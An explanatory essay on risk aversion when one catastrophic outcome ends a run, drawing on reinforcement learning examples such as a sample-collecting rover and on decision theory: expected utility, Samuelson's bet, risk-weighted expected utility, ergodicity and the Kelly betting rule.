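# Risk aversion in sequential decisions where one catastrophic outcome ends the run

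## The argument for caution when a run can end early

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker acts repeatedly and each action affects later choices. Engineers and economists model robots, investment portfolios, medical treatment and much else this way. In some of these problems one bad outcome ends the run, as when a rover sinks into sand where nobody can reach it, a bank fails, or a company closes its driverless-car programme after a crash. A common argument is that decision-makers in this position should accept somewhat lower average performance if it is steadier. This argument is based on ideas from the economics of risk and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

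### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot collects rock samples on another planet. Each morning it can cross loose sand to a richer site and pick up five samples, or stay on firm rock and pick up three. Each time it crosses, it might sink and get stuck permanently.

The robot's *state* each morning is either mobile or stuck. The two routes are its *actions*, and the samples are its *rewards*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "always cross the sand". A *run* is the whole sequence of decisions from the first morning until the mission ends or the robot sinks, and the *return* is the total reward over that run. Two runs of the same policy can have very different returns because chance determines when the robot sinks. *Expected return* is the average return over very many independent runs, and *return variance* measures how widely returns spread around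 that average.

Many models give later rewards less weight. They use a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every further step of delay, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, five samples a day for three days count as 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 instead of 15. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains in its introduction to the field that a factor close to 0 produces short-sighted behaviour. The distant future keeps nearly its full weight when the factor is close to 1.

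"Stuck" is an *absorbing state*, a state with no way out. Entering an absorbing state that offers no further reward is *ruin*. A policy's *ruin probability* is its chance of ruin within a stated time, or ever. A ruined robot loses its *continuation value*, the further return it could have expected if the run had continued.

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) call this the field's traditional objective. They point out that it doesn't account for the spread of returns, which can make two policies with the same expected return very different in risk.

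### Risk-neutral and risk-averse choice

A *risk-neutral* decision-maker ranks policies by expected return alone. A *risk-averse* one will accept a lower expected return for less variability or a smaller chance of a bad result.

Suppose the robot's owners can choose between 40 samples for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 samples or nothing. The toss averages 50 samples, so risk-neutral owners would choose it, but many people would take the 40. Economists describe that preference with a *utility function*, which converts amounts into how much the chooser values them, and they compare average utility instead of average amount. If utility is the square root of the number of samples, the certain 40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the toss has an average utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the owners prefer the 40. A certain 25 samples would also have a utility of 5, so 25 is the *certainty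 equivalent* of the toss. These owners would give up as much as 25 samples of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty.

This happens because the square root is *concave*, meaning that its graph bends downwards and each extra sample adds less utility than the one before. The first 50 samples add 7.07 units and the next 50 add only 2.93, so owners who hold 50 and accept the toss risk losing 7.07 units for an equal chance of gaining 2.93. For any concave function, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes is never more than the utility of their average, so someone with such a function never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain. A straight-line utility function makes someone risk-neutral, and one that bends upwards makes them risk-seeking.

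One concave function turns up throughout the technical literature. This is exponential utility, −e^(−λx), where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. When λ is small, its certainty equivalent is roughly

mean − (λ/2) × variance,

and the formula is exact if returns follow a bell curve. It turns "give up some average for some steadiness" into an exchange rate, with each unit of variance costing λ/2 units of average return.

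Thoppe and colleagues combine an absorbing state with exponential utility in a small example. In the ordinary state, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but with probability 0.01 it leads to a bad state where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bad state has a value of −100. Under risk neutrality, the risky action is better, with a value of about 0.917 against 0.826 for the safe one (assuming a return to the risky action on the next step). Under a step-by-step version of exponential utility, the risky action's value falls to about −47.6 and the safe one's to 0.

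Returns vary widely around that average of 0.917. If the decision-maker always takes the risky action and falls into the bad state after k steps, the return is 10 − 110 × 0.9^k. This is negative if the fall comes within the first 22 steps, as it does in about one run in five, and the worst case is −89. The other runs return between 0 and 10. But if the bad state carried no penalty and only ended the rewards, always taking the risky action would beat always playing safe in every run, so no degree of risk aversion could justify the safe choice.

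The argument for caution depends first on whether it makes sense to be risk-averse about rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that maximising expected total reward is already a case of maximising expected utility. If the reward numbers express how good each outcome is, all things considered, then applying a concave function to them counts the same caution twice. By contrast, *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2021) takes the view that, in practice, designers choose rewards to separate good behaviour from bad, and the total is rarely what anyone ultimately wants.

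The paper's example is a walk beside a cliff, with some chance of a random slip towards the edge. The path with the highest average reward leaves room to recover when the slip probability is 0.1, but runs along the edge when it is 0.01. The paper uses this to argue for valuing each state by its worst possible outcome instead of its average. That seems too quick, because if the penalty for falling is right, the shorter path may be worth the risk at the lower slip rate. If the penalty is too small, a larger one would move the best path away from the edge. The paper argues more convincingly that tuning penalties until the behaviour looks right is tedious and impractical in real applications.

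### How a small daily risk adds up

Suppose a robot has the same chance p of failing each day, whatever happened on earlier days. It survives n days with probability (1 − p)^n. Its average life, L days, includes the first day, and with probability 1 − p the robot then has the same prospects as a new one. So L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p.

| Daily chance of failure | Average life | Survive 90 days | Survive 365 days |
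|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | 40% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 200 days | 64% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 91% | 69% |

At a daily risk of 1%, under 3% of such robots last a year. Their mean life is 100 days, but half are lost by day 69, because a few long-lived robots raise the mean. Cutting the daily risk from 1% to 0.5% multiplies the chance of lasting a year by about six. A constant p is a simplification, since real machines wear out and their operators learn the terrain. But the risk still compounds when p varies, because the chance of lasting a year is the product of each day's chance of survival.

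### The argument in numbered premises

1. Expected return is a good guide to choice because results average out over many trials.
2. Some outcomes remove all later trials.
3. A policy with more variable results meets such outcomes more often.
4. So a decision-maker who faces such outcomes should trade some expected return for steadiness.
5. A decision-maker that learns while operating must also avoid dips in performance between one version of its policy and the next.

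The fourth line follows from the first three, and the fifth extends it to systems that change as they run. Technical papers tend to present the argument in pieces, as motivation in their opening paragraphs.

*Episodic Risk-Sensitive Actor-Critic* (Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, 2012) gives the example of tuning a humanoid robot's walking gait. The same gait has a different cost on each trial because the sensors and motors are noisy and the ground is uneven. Minimising the average cost is reasonable here, and the vast majority of algorithms do so. Kuindersma et al. suggest that if the robot were sent to the moon, predictable policies might be preferable even if their average cost were slightly higher. They score a policy by its expected cost plus κ times the standard deviation of its cost, where κ = 0 is risk-neutral and a positive κ is risk-averse. They tried the method on a real robot.

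The passage doesn't explain why the moon should make a difference. The natural reason is premise 2, since nobody is there to pick the robot up. A contrast later in the same paper fits that reading: a robot attached to a safety apparatus in the laboratory might use a negative κ and seek out risk for the sake of rare low-cost trials to learn from. A fall there would end only one trial.

In *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, which includes work on a two-legged robot, Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020) argue more directly that safety on average is a reasonable standard only when what matters is behaviour over many runs. The "many trials" in premise 1 can mean many runs or many days within one run. An operator with a thousand robots will see something close to the average over runs, even though some of the robots sink. A team with one robot gets one run, so it can average only over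 the days within that run, and there are fewer of those if the robot sinks.

Premise 3, the link between variability and ruin, depends on the environment and can fail. Variance counts lucky surprises as well as unlucky ones, so a robot that occasionally finds fifty samples at once has highly variable returns without being any nearer to the sand. The premise is more plausible when the danger lies along the route and the same random disturbances cause both the ordinary variation and the disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) simulates such a case. A rover travels to a target along the edge of a cliff, with random disturbances representing events such as slipping on sand, and incurs a penalty of 100 if it enters the cliff region. The more risk-averse the rover's objective, the further from the edge it travels.

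The step to premise 4 also needs care, because the danger of ruin does not always favour the predictable choice. *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization*, a later paper by Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, gives two examples. A robot near a large crater might sensibly use a more predictable gait, even if it wastes some energy. A robot that has a low battery and is far from a power source may have to risk a fast and unpredictable gait, since the steadier ones would probably not get it there.

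A deeper difficulty is that maximizing expected return already takes ruin into account. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models a risk-neutral agent facing an absorbing catastrophe such as death, bankruptcy or exclusion. When both available actions improve the agent's position on average, the agent chooses the safe one near the catastrophe, even though the risky one has the higher immediate payoff, because it could lose the return it expects from continuing. Maximizing expected return therefore produces some caution without any added risk aversion, and anyone who holds premise 4 has to explain why a decision-maker needs more.

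The clearest source for premise 5 is *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, by Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019). They name finance, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where controlling uncertainty matters as much as maximising expected returns, though their own tests were on simulated investment and trading. They measure variation in reward from step to step as well as in the total, because an investment bank, for example, has to watch the risk of its positions daily to stay stable. They also distinguish the risk that comes from chance in the environment, which remains however well the system has learned its task, from *model risk*, which comes from imperfect knowledge and the resulting imprecise optimisation.

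Model risk matters most when a system learns while deployed, because every intermediate version of the policy then acts in the real world. A bad update can make the policy worse. Bisi and colleagues call this *performance oscillation*, and to avoid it they want each new version to come with a guarantee of improvement on the last. Even a temporary decline could end many runs. Suppose a robot will eventually learn a policy with a 0.1% daily chance of failure, but spends its first 30 days on versions with a 3% chance. Only 0.97^30, or about 40%, of such robots would survive long enough to use the better policy.

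## Whether long-run averages justify maximising expected value

Premise 1 of the argument for caution is that expected return is a good guide to choice because results average out over many trials. Philosophers and economists have debated the same idea for all kinds of choices, using the broader term *expected value*, which means the average of an option's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Expected return is the expected value of a run's total reward.

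### What the law of large numbers guarantees

Suppose someone takes the same gamble n times, and the results are independent, so that one outcome doesn't change the chances of another. Each gamble has expected value μ and variance σ². The *law of large numbers* is the theorem that the average result per gamble approaches μ as n grows. In its weak form, for any margin ε > 0,

P(|average − μ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

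Under the strong law of large numbers, the average converges to μ with probability 1. The weak law has a short proof when the variance σ² is finite. Variances of independent results add, so the total of n results has variance nσ² and their average has variance σ²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average differs from μ by more than ε is at most σ²/(nε²), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

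The long-run argument builds on this. If option L has a higher expected value than option M, L's average settles near a higher number. Over enough repetitions, always choosing L almost certainly yields more than always choosing M, so anyone who wants more should choose L each time.

But people end up with totals, and totals don't converge as averages do. A reader made this objection to Schwarz (2018), whose post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* puts the argument in terms of totals. If a fair coin pays +1 or −1, the average after n tosses approaches 0, but the total is typically about √n away from 0. The argument still holds because the expected gap between two options grows in proportion to n, which eventually exceeds √n, though this can take a very long time.

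An example from Wilkinson (2022), in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?*, shows how long the run must be. A donor with $50 can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person of blindness. The same $50 could support lobbying for better sanitation, which has a 1-in-100 chance of sparing 101 people from blindness and otherwise achieves nothing. For simplicity, Wilkinson counts each person spared as a cure. Lobbying then has the higher expected value, at 1.01 cures against 1 for surgery.

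If the donor faces this choice 10,000 times, surgery produces exactly 10,000 cures. Lobbying produces 10,100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,005. It produces more cures than surgery only if it succeeds at least 100 times, which has about a 51% chance of happening. The donor would need about a million repetitions for an 84% chance that lobbying produces more cures, and about four million for a 98% chance.

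### A favourable bet at lunch

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes a bet he offered to colleagues over lunch. They would call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. Stefánsson (2020) notes in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* that they lose money only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. But Samuelson argued that the colleague was making a mistake, at least if he wanted to maximise expected utility. The tiny chance of loss doesn't by itself justify taking the bets, because the possible loss has grown to $10,000.

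Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during a series should refuse the whole series. Suppose this person has taken 99 bets and has one left. They would refuse the last bet whatever their wealth after the first 99, so they should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof depends on the colleague refusing the single bet at every level of wealth. The first 99 bets could leave him anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer, and someone $19,800 richer might be willing to risk $100. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that a long series could then be worth taking, and Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting such a series can be consistent with expected utility.

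However, more bets can make an offer worse. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculated how much wealth people need before they will accept the lunch bet, using utility functions that are standard in economics. With a utility of −1/wealth, anyone with more than $400 accepts one bet, but only people with at least $1,103 accept eleven. Losing all eleven would cost $1,100. The chance of that is only 1 in 2,048, but this utility function falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no likely gain can compensate for a small chance of losing everything.

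Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which would have reduced the risk by dividing it. Taking a hundred full-sized bets adds risks together. Similarly, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, and each of its owners becomes safer only if the number of owners doubles too.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

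Many people find the colleague's preferences sensible, and some philosophers have looked for a theory that permits them. The best-known such theory is *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), which Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In ordinary expected utility, risk aversion comes from the curvature of the utility function. Buchak adds a *risk function* r, which changes how much weight each probability gets.

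To calculate a gamble's REU, list its possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(chance of at least uⱼ)

Risk-weighted expected utility is the same as ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. Buchak's usual example of a cautious risk function is r(p) = p², under which a gamble is worth the average utility of the worse result from two independent tries.

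Suppose the colleague uses r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. One lunch bet is worth −100 + 300 × 0.5² = −$25, so he refuses it. Two are worth −$12.50 and three about $9.40, so he accepts a set of three. A hundred are worth about $4,150. His two answers at lunch are therefore consistent.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this success is mostly an illusion. People make risky choices every day, such as between a reliable way to travel and an unreliable one, or between a dull restaurant and an erratic one. For someone with a cautious risk function, each gamble's worth depends on the others that accompany it, so future choices are relevant to the current one. Thoma also assumes *resolute choice*, which means picking the best plan for the whole series and sticking to it. As the series gets longer, the REU per gamble approaches the gamble's ordinary expected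 utility. A resolute person who considers a lifetime of small gambles will therefore choose almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, and the colleague should have accepted the single bet.

Thoma limits this conclusion to small stakes. It also depends heavily on resolute choice, which Stefánsson rejects. If the colleague is offered one bet a day for a hundred days, he will refuse the last one because no more bets follow it. On day 99 he can foresee this, so he refuses that bet too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. He therefore refuses all hundred bets, although he would have accepted them as a package and would even pay someone to force him to take them. Stefánsson thinks this is unfortunate but not irrational, because it can't be rational to choose against what one prefers at the time.

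The dispute matters less when engineers fix a robot's policy before launch, because they choose the whole plan at once.

### Extending the argument to moral choices

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2021), uses the long run to argue about how to help other people. Suppose that 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another is sure to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if health agencies faced a hundred such outbreaks, always taking the risky response would save 50,000 people on average, against 40,000. The chance that it would save fewer is about 1.8%. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties.)

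The outbreaks don't have to be identical. Zhao argues that almost everyone should prefer a series of options with higher expected values to a series with lower ones if the series is long enough, the outcomes are independent, and no single decision matters so much that it outweighs the rest. The exception is someone who is extraordinarily risk-averse, for whom the badness of a loss grows exponentially, or faster, with its size. A large overall loss becomes very unlikely in a long series of favourable gambles, but for such a person it can be bad enough to outweigh its low probability.

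Zhao offers two ways to apply the argument about a series of choices to a single choice. One is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan for a lifetime of choices and sticking to it. The other is to follow the rule that would give the best results if everyone followed it, so that the averaging happens across many people. The second could apply to someone who makes only one such choice, but it requires that person to care about the combined result of everyone's choices, as a public health official might. The owner of a single rover has less reason to care how other people's rovers do.

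### How far the long-run theorems reach

Wilkinson accepts much of this and proves several theorems that support it. If L has a strictly higher expected value than M, then beyond some number of repetitions, repeating L also has a higher expected utility than repeating M. This holds if the chooser's *absolute risk aversion*, a measure of how sharply the utility function bends at a given level of wealth, either always rises or always falls as wealth increases. A parallel theorem covers REU with any continuous risk function.

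The expected utility theorem also needs Zhao's limit on how quickly losses get worse. The utility function −e^(−x) − e^(−2x), with x in hundreds of dollars, has absolute risk aversion that falls steadily as wealth rises, but someone with this function would refuse any number of Samuelson's bets.

For the choice between surgery and lobbying, a donor whose utility is the square root of the number of cures prefers lobbying after about 2,540 repetitions. A donor with utility ln(cures + 1) switches to lobbying at about 5,060. At 10,000 repetitions, this second donor's expected utility is 9.22 from lobbying and 9.21 from surgery.

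Wilkinson reports that a donor who uses REU with r(p) = p² switches to lobbying after only 11 repetitions, but this is a miscalculation. With 11 donations, the chance of any lobbying success is about 10%. Squaring that gives about 1%, so lobbying is worth about 1.1 cures, against 11 for surgery. At 10,000 repetitions, lobbying is worth about 9,530 cures against 10,000, and it overtakes surgery only at around 320,000 repetitions. The corrected figures strengthen Wilkinson's main point that a theorem about what happens eventually may have little bearing on a human life.

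Some disagreements persist however long the series is. If the gamble and the safe option have equal expected values, such as a coin toss for two cures or none and one cure for certain, a risk-averse person prefers the safe option however many times the choice is repeated. Disagreement can also persist for people with exponential utility, the function that Thoppe and colleagues use. Their absolute risk aversion is constant, so winning or losing earlier bets never changes their view of the next one, and if they refuse a bet once, they will refuse any number of them.

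Wilkinson also considers choices that people make only once. Two further theorems show that the option with the higher expected value is again better if enough unrelated risky choices follow. But if the donor uses r(p) = p² and chooses between surgery and lobbying just once, lobbying is the better choice only if about eight million or more coin tosses follow, each for two cures or none.

For any fixed number of later choices, some stakes are high enough to make a moderately risk-averse person choose a safer option over one with higher expected value. Wilkinson gives the example of a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Moderate risk aversion and expected value maximisation can therefore disagree about important decisions even if they agree about everyday ones. If people don't commit themselves to lifelong plans, the theories can also disagree near the end of life, when few later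 choices remain. An elderly philanthropist writing a will may have good reason to be cautious even if a younger one doesn't.

### When a choice changes the number of trials

The long-run argument holds only if the trials are independent. Zhao points out that if a single coin toss settled all hundred lunch bets, the colleague would win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused one bet would want that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs gives the example of antibiotics, where one failed course makes the next more likely to fail because resistant bacteria may have spread.

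The long-run argument also requires the value of gains to add up across repeated choices. For most people, winning $10 million over ten games of roulette isn't worth ten times as much as winning $1 million in one game. The argument works better for curing blindness, since the hundredth person's sight matters as much as the first's.

The remaining assumption is that earlier choices don't affect which choices the agent faces later. Schwarz states this assumption and gives a bet that violates it. A gambler starts with £1 and may stake everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads triples the stake and tails loses it. Every bet is favourable, since it multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 on average. But after ten tosses, a gambler who always bets has £59,049 with probability 1 in 1,024, and otherwise has nothing. The expected value is about £57.67, and the chance of ruin is 99.9%. If the tosses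 continue without end, ruin is practically certain.

The law of large numbers doesn't help this gambler, because the first tails ends the series. A few thousand gamblers who pooled their winnings after ten tosses could expect to do well, but a gambler playing alone has no other results to pool. If the gambler staked only part of the money on each toss, the series could continue after a loss.

The sample-collecting robot example shows the effect of ruin when the stakes don't grow. Each day the robot crosses the sand, it has a 1% chance of sinking before it collects that day's samples. For a single day, crossing is still better than the rock, with 4.95 expected samples against 3. Over a 365-day mission, however, the rock yields 1,095 samples, while daily crossing yields only about 482 on average because most robots that cross every day sink early.

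The robot's owners can correct this mistake by comparing expected returns over the whole mission, which favours the rock. For Schwarz's gambler, the same comparison still favours betting, since betting on all ten tosses has an expected value of £57.67, against £1 for never betting. So premise 2, that some outcomes remove all later trials, not only reduces the number of trials available for averaging but also undermines the step from "this is the better choice today" to "this is the better choice every day". Whether it also counts against maximising expected return over the whole run depends on the case.

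Even an organisation with favourable odds and many trials can be ruined. Samuelson noted that a casino's managers can set the odds in their favour but can't rule out a run of bad luck that bankrupts the casino.

### Choices that nobody can repeat

If repetition is the reason to maximise expected value, that reason doesn't apply to someone with only one chance. This doesn't show that they should be risk-averse, just as it doesn't show that they should seek risk. Ahmadi and colleagues come close to inferring risk aversion in this way when they say that safety on average is a reasonable standard only over many runs.

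Almost everyone offered a single choice between one certain cure and a 99% chance of a thousand cures would take the gamble, even though they will not repeat it. Some reason for weighing payoffs by their probabilities must therefore apply to single choices. A reason for caution would also have to rest on something other than the lack of repetition, such as the importance of getting at least some result.

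The standard defence of expected utility works for a single choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from rules, or *axioms*, that a rational person's preferences between gambles should obey:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
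- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, if whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

Anyone who obeys these axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. We can give the worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with some chance of the best. That chance is the outcome's utility. Independence implies that the person can replace each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent gamble between the best and worst. The whole gamble then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the gamble's expected utility. A rational person prefers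 the gamble with the higher chance of the best outcome.

The axioms rank gambles without relying on long-run averages. If the robot's owners find 40 samples exactly as good as a 63% chance of 100, for example, the axioms require them to take the 40 over a coin toss for 100 or nothing, because the toss gives only a 50% chance of 100.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in each option, so having both preferences violates independence. Buchak's theory allows both. Briggs also reports a different objection in the Stanford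 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that choices fitting a utility function don't show that the person really has those utilities, because other descriptions may fit the same choices.

The axioms support maximising expected *utility*, which is weaker than premise 1. As Zhao stresses, they don't require anyone to maximise expected money, cures or samples, because they leave the shape of the utility function open. Two gamblers can therefore satisfy the axioms and still respond differently to Schwarz's bet. A gambler who values every pound equally should accept it on every toss. A gambler whose utility is the square root of wealth should refuse it on the first toss, because betting the £1 has an expected utility of ½ × √3, or about 0.87, while keeping it has a utility of 1.

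## Growth and ruin when gains and losses compound

A run of bets can go badly without any single fatal result when gains and losses *compound*, meaning that each result multiplies whatever the earlier ones left. Invested money compounds, and so does an animal population, because next year's births depend on how many animals survive this year. The robot's rock samples only add up, so a poor haul on Tuesday doesn't shrink Wednesday's.

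### A coin that adds 50% or removes 40%

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) gives a well-known example of compounding, in which a fair coin adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Each toss multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 on average, so a player who starts with $100 has an expected $110.25 after two tosses. But the four equally likely sequences leave $225, $90, $90 and $36, so the player has a 75% chance of losing money.

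One heads and one tails, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. About half the tosses in a long series are heads, so the typical factor per toss is √0.9, or about 0.949, which is the *geometric mean* of 1.5 and 0.6. For a player who starts with $100, mean wealth after 100 tosses is $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150, but median wealth is $100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents.

Only about 14% of players are ahead after 100 tosses, and about 1% have at least the mean. More than half of the mean comes from players who throw at least 71 heads, about one player in 62,000.

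Wealth never reaches exactly zero in this game, so the game has no absorbing state. But casinos have minimum bets and companies have bills to pay, so a large enough loss can still end the run.

### Why variability slows growth

Let x be the proportional gain in one round, with mean m and variance s². Final wealth is the starting amount multiplied by (1 + x) for every round, so its logarithm is a sum:

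ln(final wealth) = ln(starting wealth) + ln(1 + x₁) + … + ln(1 + xₙ)

If the rounds are independent, the law of large numbers applies to this sum. The average of the logarithms approaches its expected value, which is the long-run growth rate g. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2. The average of x² is s² + m², and m² is usually small enough to ignore, so

g ≈ m − s²/2.

Investors call the loss of half the variance *variance drag*. Peters's coin has a mean gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the approximation gives 0.05 − 0.101 = −0.051, close to the exact value of −0.053. A coin that adds 15% or removes 5% has the same mean gain, but its standard deviation is only 0.10, so typical wealth grows by about 4.5% a toss.

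The formula matches the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with λ = 1. But here the penalty on variance comes from multiplying gains and losses, so it lowers the typical result even for people who don't mind risk. Compounding therefore gives some support to premise 4, the case for trading average performance for steadiness, without relying on premise 2. This support applies only to decision-makers whose results multiply and who care about the typical outcome.

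### The Kelly rule

A player can reduce variance drag by betting only part of their wealth. According to *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*, John Kelly worked out in 1956 what fraction to bet for the fastest long-run growth.

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays b dollars of profit per dollar staked, and otherwise loses the stake. A player who stakes a fraction f of their wealth every time has the growth rate

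g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where its derivative is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = p − (1 − p)/b.

The result equals the expected profit per dollar staked, pb − (1 − p), divided by the odds, b, so gamblers remember it as "edge over odds". If the expected profit is zero or negative, the best stake is zero.

For a fair coin that pays 2 to 1, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 0.25, or 25% of wealth.

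| Share of wealth staked | Average factor per toss | Typical factor per toss | Median after 100 tosses, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.06 | 1.046 | $88 |
| 25% | 1.125 | 1.061 | $361 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1 | $1 |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.79 | almost nothing |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0 | $0 |

The average factor keeps rising with the stake, but the typical factor falls once the stake exceeds 25%. The bottom row is Schwarz's triple-or-nothing bet. The best stake for Peters's coin is also 25%. A player who exposes that share gains 12.5% or loses 10% of their total wealth on each toss, and typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a toss.

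### Why practitioners stake less

Even with known odds, the Kelly rule produces wide swings in wealth. Ziemba (2016) defends the rule in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* and reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. In 1,000 repetitions, the median bettor who followed the rule finished with $17,269, but 13% finished no richer than they started, and the unluckiest had $18 left. Bettors who staked half as much had a median of $8,043. Fewer than 5% of them failed to make a profit, and the worst result was $145.

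Staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies the mean gain m by f and the variance s² by f², so growth is roughly fm − f²s²/2. This peaks at f = m/s². Doubling that stake reduces growth to zero, but halving it still gives three quarters of the maximum growth, which is why halving is popular.

Bettors also have reason to be cautious because they usually have to estimate the odds. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) simulates a stock whose price rises by half or falls by a third each period, with equal probability, alongside a bond that pays 5%. The best plan is to keep about 20% of wealth in the stock, which gives typical growth of about 5.3% a period. But a trader who thought the stock had a 55% chance of rising would put 46% into it, and typical growth would drop to about 4.8%, less than the bond pays. A mistake of that size is hard to rule out, because it takes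 about 400 observations to measure a probability near 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Estimates also tend to be too optimistic, because bettors choose the bets that look best, including many they have overrated. A common statistical correction is to *shrink* estimates, or move them towards a more ordinary value. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes research suggesting that a reduced Kelly stake with known odds is equivalent to a full Kelly stake based on shrunken estimates. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) calls the reduced stake perhaps the most common remedy for bad estimates.

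### Averages over time and averages over parallel cases

Nobody disputes the arithmetic of Peters's coin. The dispute is about what a decision-maker should maximise.

Peters borrows a term from physics and calls a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time in one long run equals its expected value, which is an average over many parallel runs. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, because its expected value grows while almost every player's wealth shrinks. Peters argues that economists have wrongly treated such quantities as ergodic for centuries. In his view, maximising an expected value makes sense only for people who can pool their results, and a single player has no parallel runs to pool.

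His alternative is to maximise the growth rate of wealth over time. When gains and losses compound, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did. When they add instead, it means maximising expected wealth. The same person should therefore look cautious in the first setting and bold in the second, without any change in personality.

Peters supports this with an experiment from Copenhagen, which Meder and colleagues later published as *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Eighteen people each started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted fixed amounts, and another 312 between gambles that multiplied their wealth. Every participant was more cautious with the multiplying gambles. The utility functions that best fitted their choices were close to linear for the fixed-amount gambles and close to logarithmic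 for the multiplying ones.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang question the experiment in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). In the preliminary version they examined, only ten randomly chosen rounds from each setting counted towards the payment, yet the analysis treated every choice as if it were the only one. Multiplying gambles are also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear. Even a flawless experiment couldn't establish how people should choose, because it would show only how they do choose.

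Their main reply is that expected utility theory assumes nothing about averages over time or parallel universes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify it even for a single choice. The theory can also explain why people turn down Peters's coin. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth would refuse to bet everything on it, since the average of √1.5 and √0.6 is 0.9997, just below the 1 they would get by not betting.

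Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth is sometimes the wrong goal. Suppose someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 each round and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. Almost everyone would choose B, which leaves $10 million with probability above 99.9%. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because B's rare loss is so large on a logarithmic scale.

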